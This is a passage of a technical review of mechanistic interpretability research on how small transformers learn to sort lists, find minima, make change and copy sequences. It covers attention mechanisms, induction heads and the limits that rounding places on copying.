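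Gatmiry and colleagues checked this by testing models on clusters without making the lists longer. Each list contained a run of consecutive integers in shuffled order, with the remaining numbers drawn at random from outside the run, and only predictions inside the run were scored. Two-stage models trained on lists of 12 or more numbers got all of these predictions right, whatever the length of the run. Single-stage models made mistakes, and those trained on lists of 32 got 89% of the numbers right when the whole list was consecutive. If the errors were independent, these models would sort only about 3% of such lists without a mistake. The chance of drawing such a list in training is about 1 in $10^{39}$.

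Single-stage models trained on lists of length 64 handled consecutive integers well, so the weakness depends on the training lists as well as on the type of solution. Large gaps remain a weakness of models trained on long lists, though two-stage models typically handled larger gaps than single-stage models trained on lists of the same length.

The idealised QK table for next-larger lookup shows why crowding is a problem for a single head. In that table, the attention score falls by a fixed slope for each unit of distance above the current number. Suppose that the slope is 0.2, that the filter removes everything up to the current number, and that many evenly spaced numbers remain above it:

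| Gap between neighbours | Attention on the right number | Numbers with more than 4% of the attention |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 95% | 2 |
| 4 | 55% | 4 |
| 1 | 18% | 8 |

The same weights that select one number in a sparse list produce a blend of eight numbers in a crowded list. The right number still has the highest score, but the MLPs and the unembedding matrix must recover it from a mixture they rarely or never received in training.

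The trained models show the same trend. Gatmiry and colleagues counted how many tokens received more than 4% of a head's attention. At the training length, the average was about 3.6 in the first layer of single-stage models and about 1.5 in each layer of two-stage models. At eight times the training length, the first-layer average rose to 8.7 in single-stage models but only to 3.1 in two-stage models.

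### Earlier attempts to sort longer lists

Yan, Swersky and colleagues had already noticed both problems, long lists and close numbers, in *Neural Execution Engines* (2020). They trained transformers to sort up to eight numbers between 0 and 255. A standard transformer did reasonably well on lists of eight, but its accuracy fell below 10% on lists of 100. Most of its errors were off by a small amount, such as 54 instead of 53. Its attention was sharp for the first few outputs but blurred after about eight, and it often wrote the same number repeatedly.

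Changes to the architecture, such as giving the model each number in binary, raised accuracy on a mixed set of random and close lists of eight from 93% to 99%, but they didn't prevent the failure on longer lists. Hiding each number with a mask once the model had written it solved this problem. The model then only has to find the smallest number it can still attend to, and it sorted lists of 100 without error. The mask keeps track of which numbers remain, whereas in next-larger lookup the QK circuit has to filter out the earlier numbers itself.

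Yan and colleagues observed that attention blurs more in long lists when the numbers are similar. Gatmiry and colleagues add that long random lists must contain similar numbers if the range is fixed, so testing a model on longer lists also tests it on numbers that are closer together.

In 2023, Awasthi and Gupta looked for better ways to train the standard architecture. When they trained models on lists of up to 20 numbers, increasing the training set from 1 million to 160 million lists raised accuracy on lists of 50 from 64% to nearly 90%, but accuracy on lists of 100 stayed below 1%. Models with up to 12 layers did no better on lists of 100. Training on the successor task, in which the model names the number that follows a given one in sorted order, helped a lot (see the previous section).

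When a two-layer model trained without the successor task sorts the list 5 17 43 78 92, the vector after the first attention layer at the separator points most strongly towards the smallest number, 5. When 43 is the last number written, the vector after the second attention layer points towards both 43 and its successor, 78. The final MLP then removes the 43, which leaves 78 as the answer. Training on the successor task made these intermediate results more accurate, especially on long lists.

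Multiplying the attention scores by a learned constant times the logarithm of the list length also raised accuracy on lists of 100, from 0% to 45.2% in models without the successor task and from 52.4% to 64.8% in models with it. Sharper attention helped, but it didn't solve the whole problem. Most of the training lists were short and therefore sparse, since five different numbers from 1 to 100 are about 17 apart on average. The models also had to count repeats.

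### How the two layers divide the work

In two-stage models, the first attention layer mainly handles small gaps and the second handles large ones. One sign of this is that the first layer attends mostly to the input list when the next number is close. As the gap grows, more of its attention goes to the separator and to numbers the model has already written, neither of which can be the next number.

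Removing the second attention layer gives more direct evidence. Without it, two-stage models can't sort random lists, but most still get every prediction right where the gap is 1. A minority do not, so how the layers divide the task varies between seeds. It can also vary with the size of the current number. In one analysis with the layer removed, predictions across a gap of 1 were nearly at chance for small current numbers and became reliable only above about 250. Accuracy levelled off at around 70% for a gap of 10 and was close to zero throughout the number range for a gap of 50.

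An ablation shows which parts a model needs, but not how much each part influences the answer when both are present. To measure this, Gatmiry and colleagues forced attention onto a number of their choice and recorded how often the model then output that number. They used 23 two-stage models trained on lists of 32 numbers from 1 to 512, and made two separate interventions:

1. They redirected the first attention layer only along the path that bypasses the second attention layer, so that the second layer's input stayed the same.
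2. They redirected the second attention layer.

At a gap of 1, either intervention could change the output, though the rates differed widely between seeds. On about 20% of inputs, each worked on its own. Redirecting the first layer worked much less often at a gap of 10 and almost never at a gap of 20, while redirecting the second layer still worked nearly every time. The second layer can therefore influence the output even at small gaps, where most models don't need it.

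### An upper bound on the next number

The second attention layer of a two-stage model picks the correct next number about 99.5% of the time at average gaps, compared with about 86% for the first. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the second layer is more accurate because the first gives it an upper bound on the answer.

Suppose the model has just written 250, and the larger numbers in the list are 262, 275 and 400. If the first layer attends to 275, it has missed the correct answer, 262. But 275 is in the list and larger than 250, so the next number can't be above 275. The second layer can ignore 400 and only has to choose between 262 and 275. A wrong choice in the first layer is still useful if it is a listed number above the current one.

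To see whether the weights work this way, Gatmiry and colleagues wrote the second layer's attention score as a function of four numbers:

$$s(z, x, t, y) = q(z, x) \cdot k(t, y).$$

Here $z$ is the current number and $t$ is the number that might receive attention. The first layer attended to the number $x$ from the position of $z$, and to the number $y$ from the position of $t$. The score depends strongly on $x$ and only slightly on $y$, and it is high when $t$ lies between $z$ and $x$.

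They then set $z$ to 250 and forced the first layer to attend to different values of $x$. The number that scored highest in the second layer usually lay between 250 and $x$, and it rose with $x$ before levelling off at around 300. So when the upper bound is far away, the second layer mostly gives its highest score to a number close to the current one, perhaps because such distant bounds were very rare in training.

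In practice, the first layer usually spreads its attention over two or three numbers. When Gatmiry and colleagues split that attention equally among two, three or four numbers, the second layer's choice followed the smallest of them rather than their average. Sorting requires this because the smallest listed number above the current one gives the tightest bound.

The upper bound doesn't explain how these models sort the most crowded lists, because the pattern breaks down when $x$ is very close to the current number, as it usually is in very long lists. The first layer's ability to handle small gaps probably matters more in those lists. The upper bound should help most at intermediate gaps, where neither layer is sufficient alone.

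Models trained on very short lists provide some evidence that both mechanisms matter for sorting longer ones. Two-stage models trained on lists of at least 16 numbers from 1 to 256 all sorted the longest lists almost perfectly, but the accuracy of those trained on lists of four varied widely. The more attention their first layer gave to the input list at a gap of 1, the more accurate they were on lists of 256, with a correlation of 0.77. Models that attended to fewer candidates in the second layer were also more accurate. These are correlations between finished models, so they don't prove that either property improves accuracy.

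### Steering a model towards one solution

Gatmiry and colleagues could control which solution emerged by changing the starting scale, the standard deviation of the random starting weights. They trained 100 seeds for each setting, on lists of 16 numbers from 1 to 128:

| Starting scale, first layer | Starting scale, second layer | Two-stage models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26% |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 100% |
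| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0% |

In their explanation, larger starting weights produce larger gradients, so the layer with the larger weights develops first. If the first layer learns to solve the task on its own, training does little to make the second useful. In single-stage models, the second attention layer almost never attends to the number the model outputs, which fits this account.

Making the second layer's weights larger doesn't guarantee good results on long lists. At a scale of 0.013, some models relied too heavily on the second layer and showed less of the usual specialization by gap size. These models counted as two-stage but were less accurate on long lists.

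Changing the scale of both layers' starting weights together had a less regular effect. With very small starting weights, about half the models were two-stage, and with very large ones, nearly all were single-stage. In between, the share of two-stage models went up and down. On other tasks, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* that overall scale determines whether a transformer learns the separate steps or memorizes the answers. Neither sorting solution relies on memorized answers, since both correctly sort new lists of the training length.

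The number range and the width of the model also affect which solution a model learns. Nearly all models were single-stage when the numbers went up to 64, and most were two-stage when they went up to 512. With numbers up to 256, all 70 models with vectors of 32 entries were two-stage, and none of the 70 with 80 entries were. The two types were about equally common at a width of around 61. Gatmiry and colleagues conclude that models tend to use the second layer when the task is hard relative to the capacity of the first. Wider vectors make it easier for one layer to tell neighbouring numbers apart.

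### A second head also prevents the failure

The failure on long lists is specific to models that rely on a single attention head. When Gatmiry and colleagues put two heads in each layer, the models could sort long lists even if they didn't need the second layer. One-layer models could also sort long lists with two heads, but not with one.

How the two heads achieve this is unclear. They might divide the number range between them, as the heads do in many of Urdshals and Urdshals' models, which would help each head separate close numbers. The trained models used the second head more consistently than the second layer. All 20 one-layer, two-head models lost most of their accuracy when either head was removed, although one head of that size would have been enough to sort lists of the training length.

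Even a single head can sort longer lists under other training conditions, as the one-layer, one-head model of Huang and colleagues does. Their model had positional encodings and trained on lists of many lengths, whereas Gatmiry and colleagues used no positional encodings and lists of one length. It is not yet known which of these differences matters.

Adding layers produced more solutions. Gatmiry and colleagues trained four-layer models with one head per layer from 50 seeds. When all layers started at the same scale, the models needed two, three or four of their attention layers. When the last three layers started at half the scale of the first, 14 of the 50 models used only the first attention layer. Those 14 failed on longer lists, while the models that used at least two layers succeeded.

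### Finding a minimum and making change

Gatmiry and colleagues also trained the same two-layer architecture to find the smallest of 16 numbers from 1 to 4,096, with repeats allowed. As in sorting, some models used only the first attention layer and others used both. But the single-stage models did better on longer lists, whereas in sorting the two-stage models did.

Two-stage models make more mistakes when many numbers are close to the minimum, while single-stage models make more mistakes when numbers repeat. Repeats are hard because the minimum can outweigh $n$ copies of the runner-up only if its score is more than $\log n$ higher, as with the maximum.

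Both kinds of difficult list become more common as lists grow, but crowding becomes common at shorter lengths. A random list of 1,024 numbers from this range has on average about 2.5 other numbers within 10 of the minimum, but only about 0.25 extra copies of the second-smallest number. In a list of 16, both averages are below 0.05. As lists grow, the two-stage models therefore start to meet their difficult lists before the single-stage models meet theirs, which could explain why the single-stage models do better. Gatmiry and colleagues did not analyze the weights of the minimum-finding models in the same detail, so it is unknown why the second layer makes crowded lists harder here.

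Their third task is making change with a greedy rule. Given a set of coin values and a target, the model repeatedly subtracts the largest coin that fits and outputs each remainder. With coins of 20, 7, 3 and 1 and a target of 31, the remainders are 11, 4, 1 and 0. Each step is a lookup much like the one in sorting, except that the model must find the largest coin that doesn't exceed the current number.

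After training on sets of eight coins, the models didn't fall into two clear groups. Removing the second attention layer reduced their accuracy by varying amounts. Models that relied more on the second layer tended to do better with larger sets of coins. Sorting showed the same relationship, but more strongly.

### Do simpler solutions generalize better?

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, give evidence for the common view that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions and that this helps them handle new data. They trained networks on half of the 128 possible inputs to a function of seven yes-or-no variables, then tested them on the other half. Changing the scale of the initial weights made the networks' preference for simple functions stronger or weaker. Networks with the weaker preference did much worse when the target function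 was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

The sorting result doesn't contradict this. Mingard and colleagues tested networks on the same kind of inputs they were trained on, and both sorting solutions are essentially perfect on lists of 16 random numbers. The solutions perform differently only when the test lists are more crowded than the training lists, and a preference for simplicity doesn't determine which one will work on those lists.

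Other researchers had already found that simplicity can hurt when the test data differ from the training data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks that relied entirely on the simplest useful feature of their inputs, even though more complex features were also informative. Such a network fails if the simple feature stops being reliable. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, found that on some datasets this tendency gets stronger late in training, and suggested that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new kinds of data.

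Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain how simplicity can both help and hurt. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data. For a solution $p$ and $n$ training examples, the cost is

$$L(p) + n\,D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the description of the solution and $D(p)$ is the average extra cost of its prediction errors. With few examples, the first term dominates and the simplest solution wins, even if it is an unreliable shortcut. With more examples, a more complex and accurate solution becomes worthwhile. With still more, the learner may adopt an even more complex solution that depends on quirks of the training data. Experiments on images of digits with misleading colours and watermarks followed this pattern.

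Both solutions to the sorting task make almost no errors on the training lists, so $D(p)$ is close to zero for both, and the theory favours whichever is shorter to describe. The single-stage solution is simpler if one counts layers, but another measure, such as the local learning coefficient, might rank them differently. A single layer has to rank all the numbers in the range precisely, whereas a second layer with an upper bound only has to rank those in a small window. Gatmiry and colleagues found that the second layer's attention scores are smoother within this window than the first layer's are across the whole range.

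Under the theory, each dataset also has one best solution. The sorting models were trained on the same lists in the same order, but they still split into two groups because their starting weights differed.

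## Copying by matching what came before

To copy a list, a model has to reproduce its order, whatever the sizes of the numbers. One way is to find the number it has just written in the source list and write the number that comes after it there. For a source $x_1, \dots, x_L$ of different numbers and a current token $t$, the rule is

$$\text{next}(t) = x_{i+1} \text{ where } x_i = t, \qquad \text{next}(\text{SEP}) = x_1 .$$

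If the source is 14 23 6 9, a model that has just written 23 finds 23 in the source and writes the token after it, 6. The model needs a separate rule to write the first token of the copy, because that token follows SEP, which has no earlier occurrence to match. After the model copies 9, the same matching leads it to SEP, which follows 9 in the original sequence and can serve as the signal to stop.

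Like next-larger lookup, this rule uses only the last number written, but mistakes have worse consequences. If a copying model writes 14 when it should write 6, it goes back to the start of the list and copies 23 again.

### The two-layer circuit

A head that attends to the earlier 23 and copies it would only write 23 again. It has to attend to the 6, and the reason to do so is the token before it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers achieve this:

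1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds a record of that token to the vector.
2. In the second layer, the induction head uses the current token as its query and the recorded previous tokens as its keys, so it attends to positions that follow an earlier copy of the current token.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token at the position it attends to, not the recorded one.

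After the model has written 14 23, the sequence looks like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | SEP | 14 | 23 |
| Recorded previous token | none | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | SEP | 14 |

The current token is 23, and only position 3 has 23 recorded as its previous token. The head attends to position 3 and copies the 6 there. The 23 at position 7 doesn't create a second match, because the record there is 14 and no token follows it yet.

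An ablation in *What needs to go right for an induction head* (2024) supports this division of labour. It removed the first-layer heads' direct effect on the output but left the second layer's attention patterns and values unchanged. Accuracy fell only from 99.99% to 99.98%, so by the end of training the first layer affected accuracy almost entirely through the information it passed to the second. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) found the same pair of heads in transformers trained to match and copy random vectors, and the heads appeared just as the loss dropped sharply.

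### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, a position's key depends only on its own token and perhaps its place in the sequence. The key for 6 is the same whether the token before it is 23 or 14, so the head can't use the preceding 23 to pick out the 6.

Without positional encodings, a one-layer model's output doesn't depend on the order of the earlier tokens. It gives the same answer after 14 23 6 9 SEP 14 and 14 6 23 9 SEP 14, although the next number should be 23 in the first case and 6 in the second. If every list has the same length, a model with positional encodings can copy in one layer by always attending the same distance back instead of matching tokens.

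Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove a more general limit that allows any positional encoding. Take $k$ bits $f_1, \dots, f_k$ and put a marker before each:

$$e_1\, f_1\, e_2\, f_2 \dots e_k\, f_k\, ?$$

One marker is a question mark and the rest are 0. The last token is also a question mark, so the correct output is the bit that follows the earlier question mark. In a single layer, the bits affect each head's output only through the weighted average of their values and their total attention weight. Neither depends on which marker is the question mark. These few numbers must therefore be enough to recover any of the $k$ bits, which requires at least $k$ bits of storage.

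With $h$ heads, vectors of $m$ entries and $p$ bits of precision, the summary holds on the order of $hmp$ bits, so $hmp$ must grow in proportion to the sequence length. Two layers can do the task with a fixed number of heads and a fixed vector size, while the precision grows only with the logarithm of the length.

The sequences in this proof repeat their symbols many times, so the proof does not directly cover lists in which every number is different. The limit is also on the layer's size, so a large enough single layer could still handle short sequences.

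### Matching more than one token

Matching a single token is not enough to copy a list when a number occurs twice. In the source 3 5 8 5 2, the number after 5 could be 8 or 2. Matching a pair of tokens removes the ambiguity, because 3 5 occurs only before 8 and 8 5 occurs only before 2.

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, give an explicit two-layer circuit for matching the last $k$ tokens. The first layer has $k$ heads, which record the tokens one to $k$ places back from each position. The second layer has one head, which compares these records with the last $k$ tokens of the sequence. If each agreement adds $\beta$ to the attention score, a position with $r$ agreements gets a weight proportional to $e^{\beta r}$.

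Suppose $k = 2$ and the model has written 3 5. The candidates in the source with two numbers before them are:

| Candidate | Two numbers before it | Agreements with 3 5 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 5 | 2 | $e^{2\beta}$ |
| 5 | 5 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 5 | 1 | $e^{\beta}$ |

SEP and the two numbers already written also have no agreements, so each has a weight of 1. With $\beta = 3$, the 8 gets 94% of the attention and the 2 gets 5%. With $\beta = 1$, they get 52% and 19%.

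Partial matches can add up, just as repeated runners-up do when a model looks for a maximum. Once the model has written 3 5 8 5, the next number should be 2, but the 8 in the source and the 8 in the output are both partial matches. The 2 outweighs the two 8s combined only if $e^\beta > 2$. In general, $e^\beta$ must exceed the number of partial matches that point to the same wrong token.

D'Angelo and colleagues found this circuit in trained models, including a standard two-layer transformer with an MLP. Their models predicted random sequences of five symbols, in which the last two symbols determined the probabilities for the next one, rather than copying lists. In that task, partial matches are useful evidence when the exact pair has rarely occurred, and the trained models gave them some attention. In copying, partial matches are only a distraction, so training should favour a larger $\beta$.

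This circuit needs another first-layer head for every token added to the match. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough for matches of any length.

### Copying very long strings

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, used matching on runs of $n$ tokens to prove that a small two-layer transformer can copy very long strings. In their construction, some first-layer heads can attend only to the last few tokens. Let $h_t$ be the average of the last $t$ token vectors at position $i$. Then

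$$(t+1)\,h_{t+1} - t\,h_t = x_{i-t},$$

because the sum of the last $t+1$ vectors minus the sum of the last $t$ leaves only the vector from $t$ places back. Doing this for each $t$ recovers the recent tokens one by one. Together they form an address for each position, which Jelassi and colleagues call a hash. The second layer finds the source position whose preceding run has the same address as the run just written, and copies the token there. For the first $n$ outputs, when there is no complete run to match, the model uses the distance from the start token and the separator.

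The model copies a string correctly if no run of $n$ tokens occurs in it twice. For random strings of length $L$ over an alphabet of $D$ letters, the chance of a repeated run is less than $L^2 D^{-n}$. Each extra token in the run divides this bound by $D$, so $n$ only has to grow with the logarithm of $L$. Among random strings of 1,000 letters from a 26-letter alphabet, about two thirds contain a repeated run of four, but only about 4% contain one of five. The guarantee doesn't cover strings that repeat a run of $n$ tokens, where the model can continue copying from the wrong place.

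Models that read the string once and keep only a fixed-size state can't copy strings of unlimited length. These include LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, and state-space models such as Mamba. If the state can take $S$ different values, the model can produce at most $S$ different outputs, so it correctly copies at most a fraction $S/D^L$ of the strings of length $L$ made from $D$ symbols. The memory therefore has to grow in proportion to the length of the string.

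*Repeat After Me* compared 12-layer transformers with Mamba models of the same size, about 160 million parameters, and a smaller LSTM. Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters, but only about 10 times as many for strings of up to 30. In another experiment, the models trained on strings of up to 50 letters. Mamba and the LSTM failed on strings only slightly longer than that, while a transformer with the restricted heads from the construction was almost perfect up to 1,000 letters. Transformers with ALiBi or no positional encoding gradually became less accurate as the strings got longer, and one with RoPE did much worse.

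Limited memory can't fully explain why the Mamba model failed. A random string of 50 letters contains about 235 bits of information, far less than the model's state can hold. Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that a model with enough memory may still not learn to use it. They also tested a lookup task in which the model finds a given sequence in a string and outputs what follows it. The fixed-memory models did poorly on long strings when the sequence came after the string, but generalized perfectly when it came first, because they could then ignore everything that didn't match. More recently, *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* found that state-space models did substantially worse than transformers with similar budgets.

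To find out whether the trained transformer matched runs, Jelassi and colleagues planted a duplicate run in each test string. Accuracy hardly changed for duplicate runs of up to four letters and began to fall at five, which suggests that the model matched about five letters at a time. The positional encoding may have determined this length. The best model had six restricted heads per layer, with windows of one to six tokens, and the construction needs exactly these windows to match runs of five. The test measured only the model's behaviour, so it doesn't show that the 12-layer model works like the two-layer construction.

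### What models learned from repeated six-letter blocks

Small models don't always learn the clean rule, even when it would work well. In one experiment, tiny attention-only transformers predicted 24-letter sequences, each a random six-letter block repeated four times, such as ABCDEF ABCDEF ABCDEF ABCDEF. The three models were an ordinary one-layer model, a two-layer model, and a one-layer model with "smeared" keys, all with four heads per layer. Smearing mixes each position's key with the key before it, which makes induction possible in a single layer.

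The eigenvalues of the models' matrices and their attention patterns suggested these procedures:

- The ordinary one-layer model copied roughly the last ten letters, favouring the most recent, and avoided writing the same letter twice in a row.
- The model with smeared keys had two heads that copied the letter five places back, which is always the right answer after the first block. Its other two heads lowered the logits of the last few letters.
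- The two-layer model also suppressed recent letters and seemed to search for the first occurrence of the next letter. This interpretation is much less certain.

Suppressing recent letters helps because each block contains only six letters, so ruling out a few removes much of the uncertainty. In all three models, the direct path also lowered the logit of the current letter. This is usually right, because the next letter in a random block matches the current one only once in 26 times.

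It is a bad guess for blocks such as AABBCC, and the weights led the experimenter to test them. Such blocks can occur in training, but fewer than one random block in 17,000 consists of three doubled letters. The table gives the average loss of two of the models:

| Test | One layer, smeared keys | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| Sequences of doubled letters | 2.31 | 2.31 |
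| XYZRST ABCDEF, then XYZRST twice | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| XYZRST ABCDEF, then ABCDEF twice | 0.73 | 6.42 |

Even on random sequences, neither model copied perfectly. A model that guessed the first block and copied the rest without error would have an average loss of at most about 0.8.

The last two rows are for sequences that never occur in training, because the first two blocks differ. The losses cover only the final 12 letters. The model with smeared keys gave a slightly higher probability to repeating the more recent block, as copying from five places back would suggest, but it gave both continuations a reasonable probability. The two-layer model strongly favored repeating the first block. Its loss of 6.42 on the other continuation corresponds to a probability of about 0.2% per letter. The two models had similar losses on random sequences, so a standard test would not have revealed this difference.

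### When training favours position over matching

Copying from five places back works in that task because every block has the same length. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) studied how variation in the training data affects whether a model learns this kind of positional shortcut or learns to match. In their task, a trigger token appears twice, and the model has to output the token that followed the first trigger. Each training sequence has $\ell$ irrelevant tokens before the first trigger and another $\ell$ between that token and the second trigger.

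When $\ell = 3$, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. A model can learn to attend from position 9 to position 5 or to find the token that follows the earlier trigger. Both methods get every training sequence right. Only the second method, matching, still works when the two stretches of irrelevant tokens have different lengths.

Kawata and colleagues trained one-layer models with 16 tokens, two of them triggers. The input to each position included the previous token, so a single layer could do the matching. When $\ell$ was always 3, the attention weights had a strong link from position 9 to position 5 and a weaker matching signal. When $\ell$ varied from 3 to 8, the matching signal became dominant.

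Their explanation is that each value of $\ell$ strengthens a different positional link, while all of them strengthen the same matching rule. If $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with a given $\ell$, the strength of the strongest positional link relative to matching is roughly

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

If $\ell$ is always 3, $R$ is 1. If $\ell$ takes the six values from 3 to 8 equally often, $R$ is about 0.27. Kawata and colleagues prove that a simplified form of training produces a model that generalizes if $R$ is low enough but fails on some new sequences if $R$ is too high. The threshold is inversely proportional to the number of triggers, because the matching signal is divided among them. Three-layer transformers with ordinary training showed the same trend, with a more gradual change.

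The same reasoning suggests that training on lists of many lengths should encourage copying by matching, because the distance back to the number to copy varies from list to list. The theorem doesn't prove this, because it assumes that triggers are a small part of the vocabulary, and any number in a copied list can act as a trigger.

Matching also needs enough repetition to learn from. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained 60 two-layer models on artificial text in which they controlled two quantities. Frequency, $P_A$, is how often a token that was followed by a different token earlier in the sequence appears again. Reliability, $P_B$, is how often the same token follows it the second time. They fitted a boundary for the formation of induction heads:

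$$P_B = 0.156 \times P_A^{-0.378}.$$

On this curve, the strongest head puts about half of its attention on the token that induction would predict. The reliability has to be about 37% if such repeats make up 10% of tokens, and about 89% if they make up only 1%. Copying a list of different numbers is far on the favourable side of the curve, since each number in the output is always followed by the same number as in the source.

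The strings a model trains on affect how it learns to copy. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings of up to 100 zeros and ones. Models trained on random strings with both symbols equally likely copied new strings of that kind perfectly but did badly when one symbol was much more common than the other, which suggests that they relied on matching. A random string of 100 symbols rarely contains the same 15-symbol sequence twice, so a long enough match is usually reliable. Long sequences repeat more often in uneven strings, which makes matches less reliable.

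Training on uneven strings led a small two-layer model with RoPE to combine matching with copying by position. Some of its first-layer attention went to the special tokens around the source, which can help locate a position, and some went to tokens a fixed distance back, as matching requires. Wen and colleagues also prove that a two-layer model with RoPE can copy by position alone, up to a length that depends on the size of the weights. They therefore conclude that the models' reliance on matching comes from training rather than the architecture.

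## Copying when the list repeats itself

Matching works when the tokens just written occur in only one place in the source. In the list a a a a, they occur almost everywhere. Take an induction head, which attends to every position that follows an earlier copy of the current token. Once the model has written $k$ of the $n$ a's, these positions are $n-1$ a's in the source, $k-1$ a's in the output, and SEP. With equal attention on each, SEP gets a share of $1/(n+k-1)$:

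| Sequence so far | Correct next step | Attention on SEP |
|---|---|---|
| a a a a SEP a | write a | 1/4 |
| a a a a SEP a a | write a | 1/5 |
| a a a a SEP a a a | write a | 1/6 |
| a a a a SEP a a a a | stop | 1/7 |

Attention on SEP is the head's signal to stop, but it is weakest when the model should stop. Matching a longer run of tokens doesn't help much. In the list a a a a, the pair a a comes before the third a, the fourth a and SEP, so matching that pair doesn't determine whether the model should copy another a or stop. The model would have to match a run about as long as the list itself to distinguish the two cases.

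Guo and colleagues use lists of one repeated token to isolate this stopping problem. The next token is always another a until the list ends, so the model can lose its place without making an error before then. In a list such as a a a b a a a c, the model must also distinguish which run of a's it has just copied, because the first is followed by b and the second by c.

### Copying by position

The alternative is to keep track of position and ignore what the tokens are. In a sequence with one separator, source item $k$ is at position $k$ and SEP is at position $n+1$. When the model is about to write item $k$, the last token is at position $n+k$. The item to copy is therefore

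$$(n+k) - k = n$$

places back. This is true for every item, and after the last one, the token $n$ places back is SEP, which tells the model to stop. The same rule handles copying and stopping, whatever the list contains.

Copying by distance is difficult because the distance depends on the length of the list. A model copying 14 23 6 9 must look back four places every time, but with a list of seven numbers it must look back seven. Position encodings such as RoPE make it easy for a head to attend a fixed distance back, but when the distance changes from list to list, the model must first work out the length.

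Wen and colleagues state a strong version of this limit as a theorem: no one-layer transformer whose attention scores depend only on the tokens and the distance between them can copy every string of zeros and ones up to length five. Their proof has a gap. They compare copying 100 with copying 001 as if only the source bits differed, but the first bit already copied differs too. A few more comparisons close the gap for the case of a single separator and a single head without an MLP.

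Consider only moments when the model has just written a 0, so that the query is always the same. Each visible bit then adds an amount to the case for writing 0 that depends only on the bit and its distance. Softmax divides the total by a positive number, which can't change which output wins. Let $h_d$ be the amount that the case for 0 gains when the bit $d$ places back changes from 1 to 0. Comparing pairs of sequences gives:

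| Next bit is 0 | Next bit is 1 | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 00 SEP 0 | 01 SEP 0 | $h_2 > 0$ |
| 100 SEP 10 | 001 SEP 00 | $h_3 > h_1 + h_5$ |
| 1000 SEP 100 | 0001 SEP 000 | $h_4 > h_2 + h_7$ |
| 00011 SEP 00 | 10100 SEP 10 | $h_1 + h_5 + h_7 > h_3 + h_4$ |

Adding the four requirements gives the same sum on both sides, so they can't all hold, and at least one of these eight predictions must be wrong.

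Two layers with RoPE are enough to copy a list with repeats, as the previous section noted. In the first layer of Wen and colleagues' construction, each token divides its attention between two neighbouring markers, in a ratio that changes slowly with its distance from them. Source tokens use the markers before the source, and copied tokens use those before the copy. The ratio therefore indicates a token's position in its list, and the second layer uses it to attend to the source token that should be copied next. In longer lists, the ratios for neighbouring positions are closer together, so the model needs larger weights to separate them.

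Training may still not find such a solution. Copying with repeats also cannot be written in C-RASP, a small programming language that researchers use to predict which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs.

### What trained models do instead

Wen and colleagues also looked at where their small two-layer RoPE model goes wrong. The model combines matching with copying by position, and its second layer should attend to the one correct source token.

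On a string of 100 symbols, the longest length used in training, the model made mistakes. The second layer attended to the correct tokens, but at regular intervals it also attended strongly to wrong ones nearby. Wen and colleagues conclude that similar-looking substrings draw the head's attention. On a string longer than any in training, the first layer's attention to the markers around the source became patchy and then broke down. So the positional method seems to fail on long strings, and the matching method on repetitive ones. The evidence is attention maps from failed examples, and it would take an ablation to show that the stray attention caused the mistakes.

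### When rounding makes stopping impossible

A model with exact arithmetic can tell when to stop copying without positional encodings. It could use the counting head that Awasthi and Gupta designed for sorting lists with repeats, which counts each source copy of a token as +1 and each output copy as −1. For a source of $n$ a's, the head's average after $k$ copies is $(n-k)/(n+k)$, which reaches zero exactly when the copy is complete.

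Computers round their results, however. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in AI, stores eight significant binary digits. A total that grows by 1 at a time gets stuck at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. Suppose the source has 1,000 a's and the program adds up the values in order. The total reaches 256 and stays there. It then falls by 1 for each a in the output, so it reaches zero after 256 copies, and the model stops 744 copies too early.

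Guo and colleagues prove that a large class of models must fail in some such way. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- The only positional signal is a bias on the attention scores, which depends on distance and levels off beyond some point. Models without positional encodings qualify, as do heads that can attend only to the last few tokens.
- Each number has $p$ bits, and the program adds up the terms in softmax attention from left to right, rounding after every addition.
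- The model always outputs the token with the highest logit.

A $p$-bit number can take at most $2^p$ values, and repeatedly adding the same amount moves a sum in only one direction, so the sum must stop changing after at most $2^p$ additions. In the first layer, all the a's start with the same vector. Far into a long run, each a attends to three groups of tokens: the fixed tokens before the run, a long stretch of identical a's whose sum has stopped changing, and the nearest a's, which are always at the same distances. The result is the same for every later a, so the next layer also receives a long stretch of identical vectors, and the same argument applies there.

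For a model with $D$ layers, the logits stop changing once the run is longer than

$$\kappa = \sum_{\ell=1}^{D} \left(n_\ell + 2^p\right),$$

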